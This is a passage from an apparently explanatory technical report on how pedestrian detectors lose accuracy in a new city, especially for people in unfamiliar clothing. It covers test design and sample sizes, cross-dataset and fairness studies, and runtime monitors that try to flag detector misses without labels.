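Average precision also depends only on the order of the detector's confidence scores. If every confidence score in the new city fell by 0.2, average precision would not change, but a car with a fixed threshold of 0.5 would miss everyone who would have scored between 0.5 and 0.7. Averaging over classes hides still more of the loss. If a detector recognises ten kinds of object and its average precision falls by 0.20 for people but stays the same for the other nine, its mAP falls by only 0.02.

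### The same detector with different people in front of it

As the earlier recall example showed, a change in the mix of clothing is enough to multiply the overall miss rate. If a share q of people wear familiar dress, then

overall recall = q · (recall for familiar dress) + (1 − q) · (recall for other dress)

Suppose recall is 98% for familiar dress and 60% for other dress in both cities.

| | Training city | New city |
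|---|---|---|
| People in familiar dress | 95% | 40% |
| Overall recall | 96.1% | 75.2% |
| Overall miss rate | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Missed per 1,000 people: familiar dress | 19 | 8 |
| Missed per 1,000 people: other dress | 20 | 240 |

The miss rate is more than six times as high in the new city. Checking the missed people one by one in the home city would already have revealed the problem, because 5% of the population there accounted for just over half of the misses.

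The developers can also use the formula to predict the loss before they ship a car. They can count outfits in ordinary street photographs of the new city and put each outfit's share into the formula. If they later measure a recall of 70% there, the change in dress accounts for about 21 of the 26 lost points, and something else, such as dust or lighting, accounts for the other 5.

The prediction depends on the 60% recall figure, which is measured on few people. A home test set of 1,000 pedestrians contains just 50 in other dress. If the detector finds 30 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 46% to 74%, so the predicted recall in the new city could be from 67% to 83%. Those 50 people may also wear different clothes from the people in the new city, and the developers filmed them in cool, clear air.

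### How many people a test needs

Suppose the developers want to show that the car misses fewer than 1% of people in one particular kind of dress, and that it has missed nobody so far. If the true miss rate is p, the probability of n independent encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the rate is below p, this probability has to be 5% or less:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

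By the rule of three, the developers need about 300 encounters without a miss to be 95% confident that the car's miss rate is below 1%. If the car misses one person, they need about 474 encounters in all, and if it misses two, about 630.

A good detector can easily fail this test. If its true miss rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 encounters without a miss. Even at 0.1%, the chance is 74%, so the developers should plan for more than 300 encounters.

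An encounter here means one person whom the car approaches and has to detect in time to stop, so ninety frames of the same woman count as one encounter. Encounters with different people may not be independent either. Suppose the 300 people come in 30 groups of ten, each group filmed on one street in one kind of light, and the results within a group have a correlation of 0.3. The 300 encounters then provide about as much information as 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 81 independent ones, which is only enough to show that the miss rate is below 3.7%.

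The miss rate per image is not enough to work out the miss rate per encounter, because misses in successive frames may not be independent. If a detector misses a person in trousers in a quarter of images, and each miss is independent, it will miss them in four frames in a row only 0.4% of the time. But if a robed person scores 0.45 in one frame, too low to count as a detection, they will probably score about the same in the next three and be missed in all four, because their clothes are the same.

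The rule of three applies to each kind of dress separately. Six kinds of dress, by day and by night, in clear and dusty air, make 24 combinations, and testing them all would take at least 7,200 encounters. The developers will probably have to test only the combinations that worry them most.

### Training on one city's streets and testing on another's

Researchers have measured the loss in performance between places mainly by training a detector on one public dataset and testing it on another. Hasan and colleagues did this with three driving datasets, filmed in Los Angeles (Caltech), cities in and near Germany (CityPersons), and 31 European cities (EuroCity Persons). The table shows log-average miss rates for three of their detectors. Cascade R-CNN is a general object detector, while CSP and BGCNet are designed specifically for pedestrians.

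| Detector | Trained and tested on Caltech | Trained on Caltech, tested on CityPersons | Trained and tested on CityPersons | Trained on CityPersons, tested on Caltech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | 6.2% | 36.5% | 11.2% | 8.8% |
| CSP | 5.0% | 43.7% | 11.0% | 12.1% |
| BGCNet | 4.1% | 41.4% | 8.8% | 10.2% |

The size of the loss depends on the comparison. The Cascade R-CNN trained in Los Angeles did 30.3 points worse on the German images than on images from Los Angeles. But the German images are harder, since even one trained on CityPersons had a miss rate of 11.2% on them. Local training could therefore have recovered about 25 of the 30 points.

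BGCNet did best of the three detectors on both home tests, but Cascade R-CNN did best on both tests away from home, so a company that chose by home score would have picked the wrong detector for a new place. Hasan and colleagues attribute the change in ranking to specialised designs, whose settings fit one dataset too closely.

The loss also depends on which dataset is used for training and which for testing. A Cascade R-CNN trained on EuroCity Persons scored 10.9% on CityPersons (lower is better), slightly better than one trained on CityPersons itself. But a model trained on CityPersons scored 17.4% on EuroCity Persons, compared with 6.9% for one trained on EuroCity Persons, which covers 31 cities. The variety of the training data seems to matter more than the geographical distance between training and test locations.

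These results provide little evidence about the effect of clothing. The researchers attribute the large loss to how few people appeared in the Los Angeles data, which had only 1,273 different individuals and about one person in every three images. The detectors are also several years old, so the figures are no substitute for testing a car sold in 2026.

Two datasets can also use different labels for the same thing. A cyclist is a "person" in COCO, a general collection of photographs, but a "rider" in Cityscapes, the street dataset behind CityPersons. A detector that uses the COCO label on a Cityscapes image can score lower even though it has found the cyclist.

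Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, measured how much of the performance loss comes from datasets using different names for similar objects. They trained the standard Faster R-CNN design separately on four datasets and tested each version on all four. In the strict scoring, only labels with the same name counted. In the lenient scoring, software replaced each predicted label with the closest in meaning from the test dataset's list.

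The detectors had an mAP of 0.198 to 0.402 on the datasets they were trained on. On other datasets, their strict scores ranged from 0.015 to 0.286. Lenient scoring raised these by only 0.012 to 0.036, so most of the loss was visual. Transfer between Cityscapes and BDD100K, an American driving dataset, scored 0.275 in one direction and 0.025 in the other, but the paper's tables and text are inconsistent about which direction scored higher. All these figures average over many kinds of object, so they do not show how many people the detectors missed.

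### Tests that score driving or answers

Some newer benchmarks measure how well software drives or answers questions about a scene. Their scores can fall for many reasons besides missed pedestrians, but the benchmarks offer useful lessons in setting up a comparison.

*Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) examined NAVSIMv1, a standard benchmark for software that plans a car's path directly from its sensors. It found that 89.6% of the test scenes lay within 4 metres of a training scene, so a model could remember a street instead of working out its layout from the images.

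Researchers divided a driving dataset again so that the training and test areas hardly overlapped, then trained one version of each model on the old division and another on the new. They compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had trained on, although the old version's training data often included other drives through the same places. The driving score runs from 0 to 100 and reflects collisions, near misses, leaving the road and progress. Training without the overlap lowered the scores of the three models that use sensors by 3.4 to 6.1 points, and the score of a model without sensors by 1.5.

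The losses were concentrated in places where an old training drive had passed. For DiffusionDrive, the model with the largest loss, the gap was 6.9 points in those places and 0.7 elsewhere. Some models predicted roads that no camera could see.

When Poh and colleagues instead tested each version on its own test set, DiffusionDrive appeared to lose only 2.1 points, and the model without sensors appeared to gain 2.3. Most of the loss did not show up in these scores because the versions were tested on different scenes.

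The main experiment tested the models on new streets in the same four cities, so it did not measure the effect of a new climate or culture. In a further test, the researchers removed Pittsburgh from the training data, and two sensor-based models scored about 11 points lower in that city. Löwens and colleagues had earlier left out Pittsburgh too and found no drop for another model, but they used partly re-rendered scenes. Whether the loss appears may therefore depend on the type of test.

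Pedestrian detectors may memorise the streets they are trained on, for instance by learning that the upright shape on a certain corner is a statue. Nobody in this work measured whether they do, but it is sensible to allow for it. The developers of the hypothetical car therefore need three test sets: streets from the training footage filmed on another day, new streets in the same city, and streets in the new city. Only the drop in performance between the last two can be due to climate or culture.

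*Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) used pairs of simulated routes to isolate the effect of one change. Both routes in a pair have the same road and traffic, but one contains something unfamiliar, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. Across seven driving models, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8% in relative terms. SimLingo's success rate fell from 79.3% of routes to 55.0%, a relative drop of 30.6%.

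A rule-based driver with access to the simulator's exact data succeeded on 97.0% of the ordinary routes and 95.3% of the altered ones, so the models' failures on the altered routes were not due to impossible tasks. A clothing test needs a similar check that a human can see the person in every image.

Some of the failures were in planning rather than detection. One model correctly detected a vehicle blocking the road and still planned to drive on at full speed. Other failures were closer to the clothing example. When animals replaced pedestrians, two models responded better to animals with a human-like build, such as deer, than to pigs or crocodiles. One of them, HiP-AD, was more likely to label an animal as a pedestrian if it had clearly visible, human-like legs, and it placed the box at the legs. This closely resembles recognising people by their trousers, though the test used simulated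 animals, not people in robes.

In *ScenePilot-4K*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models, which give written answers to questions about images. Their dataset contains 3,847 hours of online driving videos from 63 countries and regions. They trained a small model on 200,000 samples from China and tested it on samples from Europe, Japan and Korea, the United States, and a group of other countries.

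Scores for describing the scene were similar everywhere, from 85.4 to 87.4 out of 100, but scores for choosing the right driving action were very low, from 11.7 to 12.8. Wang and colleagues give no score for the same model on new Chinese footage, so we can't tell how much of the weakness comes from the change of country. A version trained on all regions scored higher on driving actions (29.5) but lower on planning overall (51.2, against 57.4 to 63.4), which makes the loss even harder to judge.

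ScenePilot-4K also shows the risk of automatic labels. Its pedestrians were marked by a YOLO detector, and only detections with a confidence of at least 0.55 were kept. A robed person detected with a confidence of 0.45 would be missing from the reference labels.

### Comparing groups of pedestrians

To find out who is missed, testers must record traits such as each person's age, sex or clothing and calculate a separate miss rate for each group. They cannot calculate separate false alarm rates, because a false alarm contains no person to assign to a group. Testers therefore usually set one threshold for all the images and compare the groups' miss rates at that threshold.

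Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019), in *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, were early to test whether pedestrian detection differs by skin tone. They asked online workers to sort pedestrians in BDD100K into lighter and darker skin types. They compared average precision for the two groups and consistently found a gap of 4 to 10% in favour of lighter skin. Neither time of day nor people being partly hidden explained the gap.

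The main test included 387 people with lighter skin and 100 with darker skin. Wilson and colleagues calculated that with 100 people, average precision could be off by 0.17, which is more than the gap they had found. Their cautious formula requires 12,000 people with lighter skin and 4,000 with darker skin to confirm a gap of 0.05. But they found a gap in the same direction across many models and on the larger training set, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Comparing recall directly takes fewer people. Testers need about 435 in each group to have an 80% chance of confirming a difference between 95% and 90%.

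Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, compared the miss rates of eight detectors on four sets of street images. This is the study by Jie Zhang's team whose early results King's College London publicised. In the latest version, the detectors missed an average of 43.9% of children and 23.8% of adults. All eight missed a larger share of children than adults, probably in part because children take up fewer pixels. The sample contained only 591 children, but the gap hardly changed when the team randomly removed up to 80% of the adults to make the groups closer in size.

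A difference in percentage points can mean different things for different detectors. Cascade R-CNN missed 5.1% of adults and 26.6% of children, so a child was about five times as likely to be missed. PRNet missed 44.7% of adults and 61.3% of children, so a child was only about 1.4 times as likely to be missed. Testers should publish both miss rates, not just the gap.

The gap between men and women was much smaller. The miss rate for women was 1.2 percentage points higher than for men overall, which could be chance, but 3.4 points higher at night, which was statistically significant.

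An earlier version of the paper reported that the detectors missed people with darker skin more often than people with lighter skin, by 7.52 percentage points. In the latest version, the gap is 0.44 points in the opposite direction, with average miss rates of 30.2% for lighter skin and 29.7% for darker skin. Both versions describe eight detectors and 3,513 skin-tone labels, so the change probably came from how the team ran or scored the detectors rather than from new pictures.

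The small average also conceals differences between detectors. All four general object detectors missed people with lighter skin more often, by 1.4 to 3.9 points. Three of the four pedestrian specialists missed people with darker skin more often, by 1.4 to 3.4 points. The evidence of Li and colleagues for a gap by age is therefore strong, but their study no longer supports a general claim that detectors miss darker-skinned people more often. (The team has since renamed the paper *Bias Behind the Wheel*.)

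Khoshkdahan and colleagues' study of pose and hidden joints avoided small samples by working out each person's pose automatically from marked points on the body. Besides the effects of hidden legs described earlier, it found that detectors were more likely to miss people seen from the side, as pedestrians crossing in front of a car usually are.

Their results also show that a fixed threshold is a poor basis for comparing detectors, because a score of 0.5 from one detector does not mean the same as a score of 0.5 from another. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.75 increased ALFNet's miss rate from 7% to 61% and Cascade R-CNN's from 1% to 11%.

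With almost 195,000 pedestrians, even a trivial difference is statistically significant. The researchers therefore also calculated Cohen's h, a measure of the size of a difference that does not grow with the sample:

h = 2 · arcsin(√m₁) − 2 · arcsin(√m₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two groups' miss rates. An h of 0.6 or more was highlighted as a high impact. In the clothing example, miss rates of 40% and 2% give an h of 1.09.

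None of these three studies compared groups by clothing. For such a comparison, annotators could record whether a garment covers the legs, what covers the head, what the person is carrying and how much the clothes contrast with the background. Distant people would be hard to label. Wilson and colleagues found that even a single annotator labelled small pictures inconsistently, so they kept only people whose boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels. A clothing test with the same limit would leave out the distant pedestrians whom a fast car most needs to detect early. With video, annotators can avoid this by labelling a person's clothes when the person is close and applying the label to earlier frames, when the person is far away.

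### Changing only the clothes

Even when testers carefully match people in robes with people in trousers on the same street, they can miss some differences between the two groups. They can avoid this by showing the detector the same person in both outfits, in the same place and light. For this they can use a volunteer, a dummy, a simulator or edited photographs.

This kind of test produces pairs of results, and the useful pairs are those where the two outfits lead to different outcomes. Suppose the testers have 200 pairs.

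| | Found in robe | Missed in robe |
|---|---|---|
| Found in trousers | 178 | 12 |
| Missed in trousers | 2 | 8 |

Recall is 95% in trousers and 90% in a robe. In 14 pairs, the system detected the person in only one of the two outfits. If clothing made no difference, those pairs should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would happen by chance only about 1.3% of the time. If the testers had instead used 200 people in trousers and 200 other people in robes, a gap in recall at least this large would happen by chance about 6% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. Pairing can detect a smaller difference with the same number of images because each person is compared with themselves.

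Tests with dummies, such as the track tests with reflective strips, give the most direct evidence about a whole car because they use its real camera, headlights and brakes. But each run takes time, so testers can try only a few outfits, and a robe on a dummy on a moving platform may not swing and fold as it does on someone walking.

A simulator can repeat the same crossing thousands of times in different clothes and weather. The clothes have to be modelled first, but Gerstenecker and colleagues added 17 animated animals to CARLA, the simulator used in the fog experiments, so adding robed pedestrians should be feasible. They do not claim that their results carry over directly to real roads, because the simulator's images are only partly realistic. If simulated cloth looks stiff or reflects light wrongly, a detector may miss a robed pedestrian because of this flaw, or detect one because the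 robe stands out unnaturally.

Editing real photographs with an image generator keeps the real street, light and camera noise, because in principle the generator repaints only the clothes. But a robe covers the gap between the legs, so the generator also has to repaint part of the background and draw a new shadow. It may also change the person's build or face. If it draws only one stereotyped kind of robe, a good result would be little evidence that the vision system can recognise people in the variety of clothes worn in a real city.

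Editing can also leave faint traces in the pixels that affect the detector, as image compression can. To check for this, the testers can use the same software to replace the original trousers with a different pair. Suppose recall is 95% on the untouched photographs, 92% with the new trousers and 84% with a robe. The editing then accounts for about 3 of the 11 percentage points lost, and the robe for about 8.

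The testers should then compare the edited pictures with real ones. If matched footage from the new city shows a gap of about 8 points between people in robes and people in trousers, the edited pictures are probably realistic enough to use for testing other garments. If the real gap is 20 points, the generator may be drawing robes that are too easy to detect, or the people in robes may differ from the people in trousers in some way the testers didn't match.

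## Detecting the shift while the vehicle is driving

Once a car is in service, nobody labels the people in its camera images, so developers can no longer count how many the detector misses. They can still use a runtime monitor, which is software that checks the images and the detector's calculations for signs that the detector may be failing while the car is driving.

A monitor can check whether an image is unusual, whether the stream of images has changed, or whether the detector is making more errors. Errors are what endanger people, but they are the hardest of the three to observe without labels. Many monitors therefore measure unusual images or changes in the stream and use them as a warning of errors.

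### Unusual images, changed streams and extra errors

Each question can have the answer "yes" while the other two have the answer "no".

| Situation | Unusual image? | Changed stream? | More errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A carnival float passes once, and the detector finds everyone on it | yes | no | no |
| The car moves from suburbs to shopping streets, both well covered in training | no | yes | no |
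| Women in black robes now stand where distant bollards stood, and their twenty pixels look the same | no | no | yes |

The last row is the concept shift described earlier. The pixels have not changed, so a monitor that uses only images cannot detect it. In the lecture slides *Dataset Shifts in Autonomous Systems*, Weimer (2019) explains more generally that if the distribution of inputs stays the same and only the right answers change, the change is unobservable without labels. Weimer also warns that detecting a shift does not show how well a classifier performs.

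*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) tested how well flagging unfamiliar images catches an image classifier's errors. Using several classifiers and 27 sets of unfamiliar images, it simulated a perfect monitor that flagged every unfamiliar image and no familiar ones. The easiest sets for this monitor contained objects the classifier had never learned to name, so all its answers on them were wrong. Even with these sets, the monitor missed more than 7% of the classifier's errors in most cases, because the classifier also made mistakes on familiar images.

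Even a monitor that detects every unusual image can reject correct answers. When researchers doubled the brightness of a set of photographs, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, so if a monitor had flagged every brightened photograph, four out of five of the answers it rejected would have been correct. Those were small photographs of single objects, but *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which concerns aircraft that use cameras to land, also states that a model can succeed on unusual inputs and fail on ordinary ones.

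In *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) used large pretrained encoders to compare street images from India with the mostly German images of Cityscapes. Several encoders distinguished the two sets almost perfectly. The researchers then tested software trained on Cityscapes to label every pixel as road, person, car and so on. On the Indian images, the regions it labelled overlapped with the correct regions by 43.6% on average. When the researchers kept only the quarter of the images that most resembled Cityscapes, the figure rose to 49.4%.

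So the monitor could detect a new location with near certainty, but discarding three-quarters of the images improved the results by only about six points. In the hypothetical car's new city, such a monitor would flag almost every frame, including the many in which the detector finds everyone.

### Scores for a single image

Out-of-distribution detection methods flag inputs that are unlike the training data. They give each image or bounding box a score and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Most start from the network's logits, the raw numbers z₁, z₂, … that it calculates for each class and then turns into probabilities.

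The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability of the most likely class:

MSP(x) = max over c of [ e^(z_c) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ) ]

A low value suggests an unfamiliar input. The energy score uses the same logits without dividing by their sum:

E(x) = −ln Σⱼ e^(zⱼ)

A high energy score suggests an unfamiliar input. Suppose the logits for "person", "vehicle" and "background" are 6, 1 and 0 for one candidate box, and 1, −4 and −5 for another. The maximum softmax probability is 0.99 for both, because it depends only on the differences between the logits. The energy is −6.0 for the first box and −1.0 for the second, which reflects the much weaker evidence for every class in the second box.

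A feature-distance score looks further back in the calculation. Let f(x) be the list of numbers, or features, that the network computes from the image, μ_c the average of those features for class c in the training data, and Σ their covariance, which records how much they normally vary and vary together. Then

D(x) = min over c of [ (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c) ]

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class. With a single feature, it is the squared number of standard deviations from the class average, so a value three standard deviations away gives a squared distance of 9.

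Researchers compare such scores in two main ways. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen shifted image gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The false-positive rate at 95% detection is the share of ordinary images a monitor flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the shifted ones. (Keser and colleagues use the mirror image of this measure. They accept 95% of the ordinary images and report the share of shifted images that the monitor also accepts.)

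Keser and colleagues found that the energy score detected road hazards, synthetic fog and synthetic rain no better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.50. Their best method reached 0.95 to 1.00. It modelled how densely the training images filled the feature space of a large encoder and flagged images that fell in sparse regions. The encoder was far bigger than the network used for the energy score, which may explain part of the difference.

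Slight shifts were still hard to detect. The same encoder and method flagged every image with thick synthetic fog, but failed to flag 36% of those with thin fog and 35% of real images taken in rain. A robe may be even harder to detect because it changes only a small part of the image.

### Why most alarms are false

When shifted frames are rare, a monitor with good scores can still raise too many false alarms to be useful. Suppose 1 frame in 1,000 is shifted, and the monitor catches 95% of shifted frames but also flags 5% of ordinary ones. In 100,000 frames, it catches 95 of the 100 shifted frames and wrongly flags 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary ones. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, or 1.9%, are correct.

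At ten frames a second, this monitor would raise about 1,800 alarms an hour, or one every two seconds. A car that braked for each one would be undriveable, and a human supervisor would soon ignore them. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%.

In a city where half the frames are shifted, however, 95% of the same monitor's alarms are correct. The share of frames it flags also rises from about 5% to 50%, which the company could notice within minutes. So even a monitor that is too unreliable to act on frame by frame can provide clear evidence that the stream has changed.

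### Comparing this week's images with the training images

Counting alarms is a crude way to compare streams. Two-sample tests are more sensitive. They measure how surprising the difference between two sets of data would be if both came from the same distribution. A classic example, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, handles only one number per item, as Weimer notes, such as an image's average brightness, but an encoder describes each image with hundreds of numbers.

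Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can compare all those numbers at once. It needs a similarity function k, which is 1 for two identical images and approaches 0 as their features move apart. A common choice is k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²), where σ sets how quickly similarity fades. With x and x′ standing for different old images, and y and y′ for different new ones,

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y)

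Suppose pairs of old images have an average similarity of 0.60, pairs of new images 0.62, and pairs of one old and one new image 0.55. Then MMD² is 0.60 + 0.62 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.12. If the two sets came from the same distribution, MMD² would be close to zero. To check whether 0.12 is large, the developers can pool the old and new images, split them at random into two groups and recalculate MMD², repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. If only three of the random splits give 0.12 or more, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

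Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old images from new ones. If the two sets have the same distribution, a classifier can beat 50% accuracy on held-out images only by luck. Suppose one reaches 56% on 1,000 held-out images, half old and half new. The standard error for guessing is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) = 0.0158, so the result is 0.06 / 0.0158 = 3.8 standard errors above chance. Guessing would score this high less than once in 10,000 tries.

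The evidence for a change is strong, but the change may be small, since the classifier still gets 44% of the images wrong. It may also have nothing to do with people, because a new camera, different number plates or traces of image compression would all help a classifier separate the two sets. The developers can at least look at the images it most confidently labels as new, which may show robes or a scratch on the lens.

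The calculation also assumes that the 1,000 images are independent, but images from the same drive are not. If they came in 100 clips of ten, with the same correlation of 0.3 as the grouped encounters described earlier, they would provide only as much information as 270 independent images, and 56% would be just 2.0 standard errors above chance. Weimer points out that nobody can check the independence assumption on driving data, because that would mean running the same scenario again. The developers should at least keep all the images from a drive in the same set, either training or held-out, so that the classifier cannot succeed by recognising a particular street.

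Repeated testing also causes false alarms. A company that tests every hour at the 5% significance level will find a "shift" about once a day even if nothing has changed.

A large distance between two sets of images is also a poor guide to the number of errors. In *Multiple Distribution Shift*, Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025) trained six detectors on simulated aerial images, each in a different kind of weather, and tested them on images with mixed weather. They singled out the fog training images as especially far from the test images. Yet the detector trained in fog found 53%, 25% and 42% of the objects in the three test sets. The detector trained in clear weather did worst in all three, finding 27%, 14% and 35%. Training on difficult images probably helped more than training on similar ones.

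### A missed person produces no box

Most scores for detectors apply to boxes. They can show that a box labelled "person" is doubtful, but if the detector misses someone, there is no box to score. A monitor could therefore flag every wrong box and still fail to detect any of the missed pedestrians.

*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) showed that this problem had distorted the standard benchmark for detecting unfamiliar objects. In one test, a detector trained on the American driving dataset BDD100K produced no box at all in 59% of the images, so the published AUROC figures came from the other 41% and didn't penalise methods for ignoring objects. When the researchers counted ignored objects too, the methods found about 14% of the unfamiliar objects that resembled the training classes, and as few as 3% of the least similar ones. The detectors had never been trained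 on these classes of object, so the percentages don't apply directly to people in robes, but the same measure would also leave out a person in robes whom the detector missed.

Removing doubtful boxes can make a detector look better without making anyone safer. Ngu and colleagues used learned rules to discard boxes that were probably wrong, such as a pedestrian overlapping a vehicle. On the first test set, the share of the clear-weather detector's boxes that were correct rose from 35% to 62%, but the share of objects it found fell from 27% to 25%.

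Sometimes the detector does draw a box around a person, but the software rejects it because the score is too low, as it did with the robed woman who scored 0.45. A monitor could count the boxes scoring between 0.3 and 0.5 before the software discards them. A sudden rise in their number would suggest that the detector was narrowly missing more people, or that the new city had more objects that look somewhat like people, such as litter bins. The count would not help if the woman scored 0.02, because hundreds of patches of wall and road score that low too.

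### Using other sensors and earlier frames

One way to notice a missing box is to compare the camera with lidar or radar. If the lidar shows an upright object about 1.7 metres tall in the car's path and the camera's detector has no box there, one of them must be wrong. Fraunhofer IKS's *What happens when AI gets confused* (2021) describes the general principle of cross-checking sensors that have different weak points.

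A monitor that flagged every upright object without a "person" box would raise many false alarms, because streets are full of posts, trees and signs. If the lidar detected 40 upright objects, only two of them people, and the camera found one of the two, the monitor would raise 39 alarms, 38 of them false. The developers could reduce the false alarms by checking only objects in the road, where there are few posts, or objects that radar shows to be moving. The monitor would then flag a robed person the camera had missed if they were walking across the road, but not if they were waiting at the kerb.

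Disagreement between sensors can be informative. In the thermal-camera experiment described earlier, a detector that handled disagreements between its two cameras separately found far more of the people whose heat was hidden. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) lists sensor disagreement as an established type of monitoring but does not test it. Its authors add that extra sensors installed only for monitoring are not always worth their cost. In a car that already uses lidar or radar for driving, the comparison adds little expense.

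The car can also check the detector's output against earlier frames. After the detector has found someone, tracking software predicts where they will be next and keeps them in the car's model of the scene if the detector briefly loses them. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a scenario with a stopped car ahead. The tracker drops the stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash.

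Tracking therefore covers short gaps. It doesn't help when the detector never finds a person at all, which is the most likely outcome if someone's clothes keep their score at 0.45 in every frame. But most people become easier to detect as the car approaches, so the company could run the tracker backwards over recorded video from each person's first detection and measure how long they had already been in view. If the typical delay is 0.2 seconds at home and 1.1 seconds in the new city, the detector is performing worse there, and the company can find this out without labelling any images. This method would still miss people the detector never found.

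### Predicting misses from the detector's internal features

A detector performs intermediate calculations on every frame, even when it produces no boxes. Developers can therefore train a second, smaller network, called a monitor, to use these calculations to predict whether the detector has missed an object. They run the detector on labelled images, mark each frame in which it missed at least one object, and train the monitor to recognise those frames. The monitor needs labels only during training, so it can run while the vehicle is driving.

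In *LFA*, Keser and Knoll (2026) trained a monitor for two camera detectors on the detectors' misses. Earlier monitors had often predicted a frame's mean average precision, which can stay high even when the detector misses a person. Their monitor combines features from several stages of the detector. On KITTI, a German driving dataset, its AUROC was 0.91 for one detector and 0.84 for the other. On the larger and more varied BDD100K, it was 0.80 and 0.72.

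On BDD100K, a simpler monitor trained only on the detectors' confidence scores performed almost the same as the new monitor, reaching 0.80 and 0.70. With the second detector, the new monitor missed 3% of the frames that contained an error, but Keser and Knoll do not say how many error-free frames it flagged.

Yatbaz and colleagues report many false alarms from TRIM, their monitor for a lidar detector. They tested it on nuScenes, a dataset of 1,000 short drives. TRIM summarises the detector's internal features in each frame and compares several frames in a row, because a person may gradually disappear behind something or the lidar returns may thin out. A frame counted as an error if the detector missed any road user within 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side.

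| Monitor | AUROC | False alarms when catching 95% of error frames |
|---|---|---|
| Highest confidence score in the frame | 0.436 | 95.7% |
| Internal features, one frame | 0.686 | 81.8% |
| Internal features, four frames | 0.704 | 75.9% |

The confidence score did worse than guessing. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that frames in which the detector misses an object tend to contain more objects, so at least one is likely to have a high score. If the detector confidently found nine people on a crowded street and missed the tenth, the street would look safe by this measure.

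Using four frames helped only a little. About 15% of the test frames contained a miss. When the best monitor caught 95% of those, only about 18% of its alarms were right, barely better than flagging frames at random. When it caught half of them, about 27% were right. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore recommend using it alongside other signals, not as an alarm on its own.

### Does the monitor share the detector's blind spot?

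One objection to these monitors is that they read the same features as the detector. If those features contain no trace of a person in a robe, the monitor will miss the person too, just when the car most needs a warning.

How serious this is depends on where the network loses the information. If the early stages respond to the robed woman's outline but the last stage gives it little weight because she has no trouser legs, a monitor connected to the early stages could still detect that something is wrong. But if the features for a woman in a black robe are the same as those for a bollard from the first stage onwards, no monitor built on them can tell the two apart.

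The results suggest that detectors often keep some of this information. For TRIM, features from the early and middle stages gave an AUROC of 0.704, against 0.637 for a late stage alone. The two monitors trained on detectors' own features would also have scored 0.5, no better than chance, if those features held none of it. But both monitors were tested on the same kinds of street they were trained on. Most missed objects there are probably small, distant or partly hidden, and a monitor can learn to recognise those conditions without learning anything about robes.

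*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) describes a monitor that compares the internal features of a YOLOv8 detector with those of a second model, DINO, a general-purpose encoder trained on images without labels. Training brings the two sets of features close together when the detector has found every person and pushes them apart when it has missed someone.

On the images of people in COCO, the general photo collection, this monitor reached an AUROC of 0.93, while three standard out-of-distribution scores calculated from the detector's own features reached only 0.52 to 0.54. The comparison is uneven because the new monitor learned from examples of missed people and the standard scores did not, so the result confirms the objection less clearly than it seems to. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge this and offer a fairer comparison, in which every monitor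 learned from such examples. Each monitor rejected the images it judged unsafe, with the false-alarm rate set at 5%, and they measured what share of the people in the remaining images the detector had found.

| Monitor | People found in the accepted images |
|---|---|
| None (all images accepted) | 64.3% |
| Trained on DINO features only | 69.1% |
| Trained on both, with an ordinary classifier | 83.7% |
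| Trained on both, comparing the two descriptions | 84.5% |

The second model adds little by itself, and the combination works best. The table does not include a monitor trained only on the detector's features, so it cannot show how much of the gain comes from having an independent model. The monitor also does not find any people the detector missed. The percentage rises because the monitor rejects images, and in a car each rejection would mean slowing down or asking for help.

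The gain shrank when the images became unfamiliar. In rain, snow and fog, the share of people found in accepted images rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%. Across six unfamiliar styles, including cartoons, sketches and bad weather, the average AUROC was 0.80. The second model can also miss the same people as the first if both learned from pictures with few robes. Running two large networks on every frame takes time that a car may not have.

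A monitor that overlooks most of the detector's errors on people in robes can still pass a test in the training city. In the earlier example, the detector misses 39 of 1,000 people there, 19 in familiar dress and 20 in other dress. If the monitor catches 90% of the misses in familiar dress and 30% of the others, it catches about 23 of the 39, or 59%. In the new city, the detector misses 8 people in familiar dress and 240 in other dress, and the monitor catches about 79 of the 248, or 32%. The overall rate falls because a larger share of the misses are people in other dress, even though the monitor is as good at catching each kind of miss as before. The developers should therefore test the monitor with the same pairs of robes and trousers they use for the detector, and report its results separately for each kind of dress.

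### Estimating accuracy without labels

A company can estimate the detector's overall accuracy on a batch of unlabelled images instead of flagging single frames. The simplest method is to average the detector's confidence scores. If boxes with a score of 0.9 are right 90% of the time, and the same holds for other scores, the average score equals the share of correct boxes.

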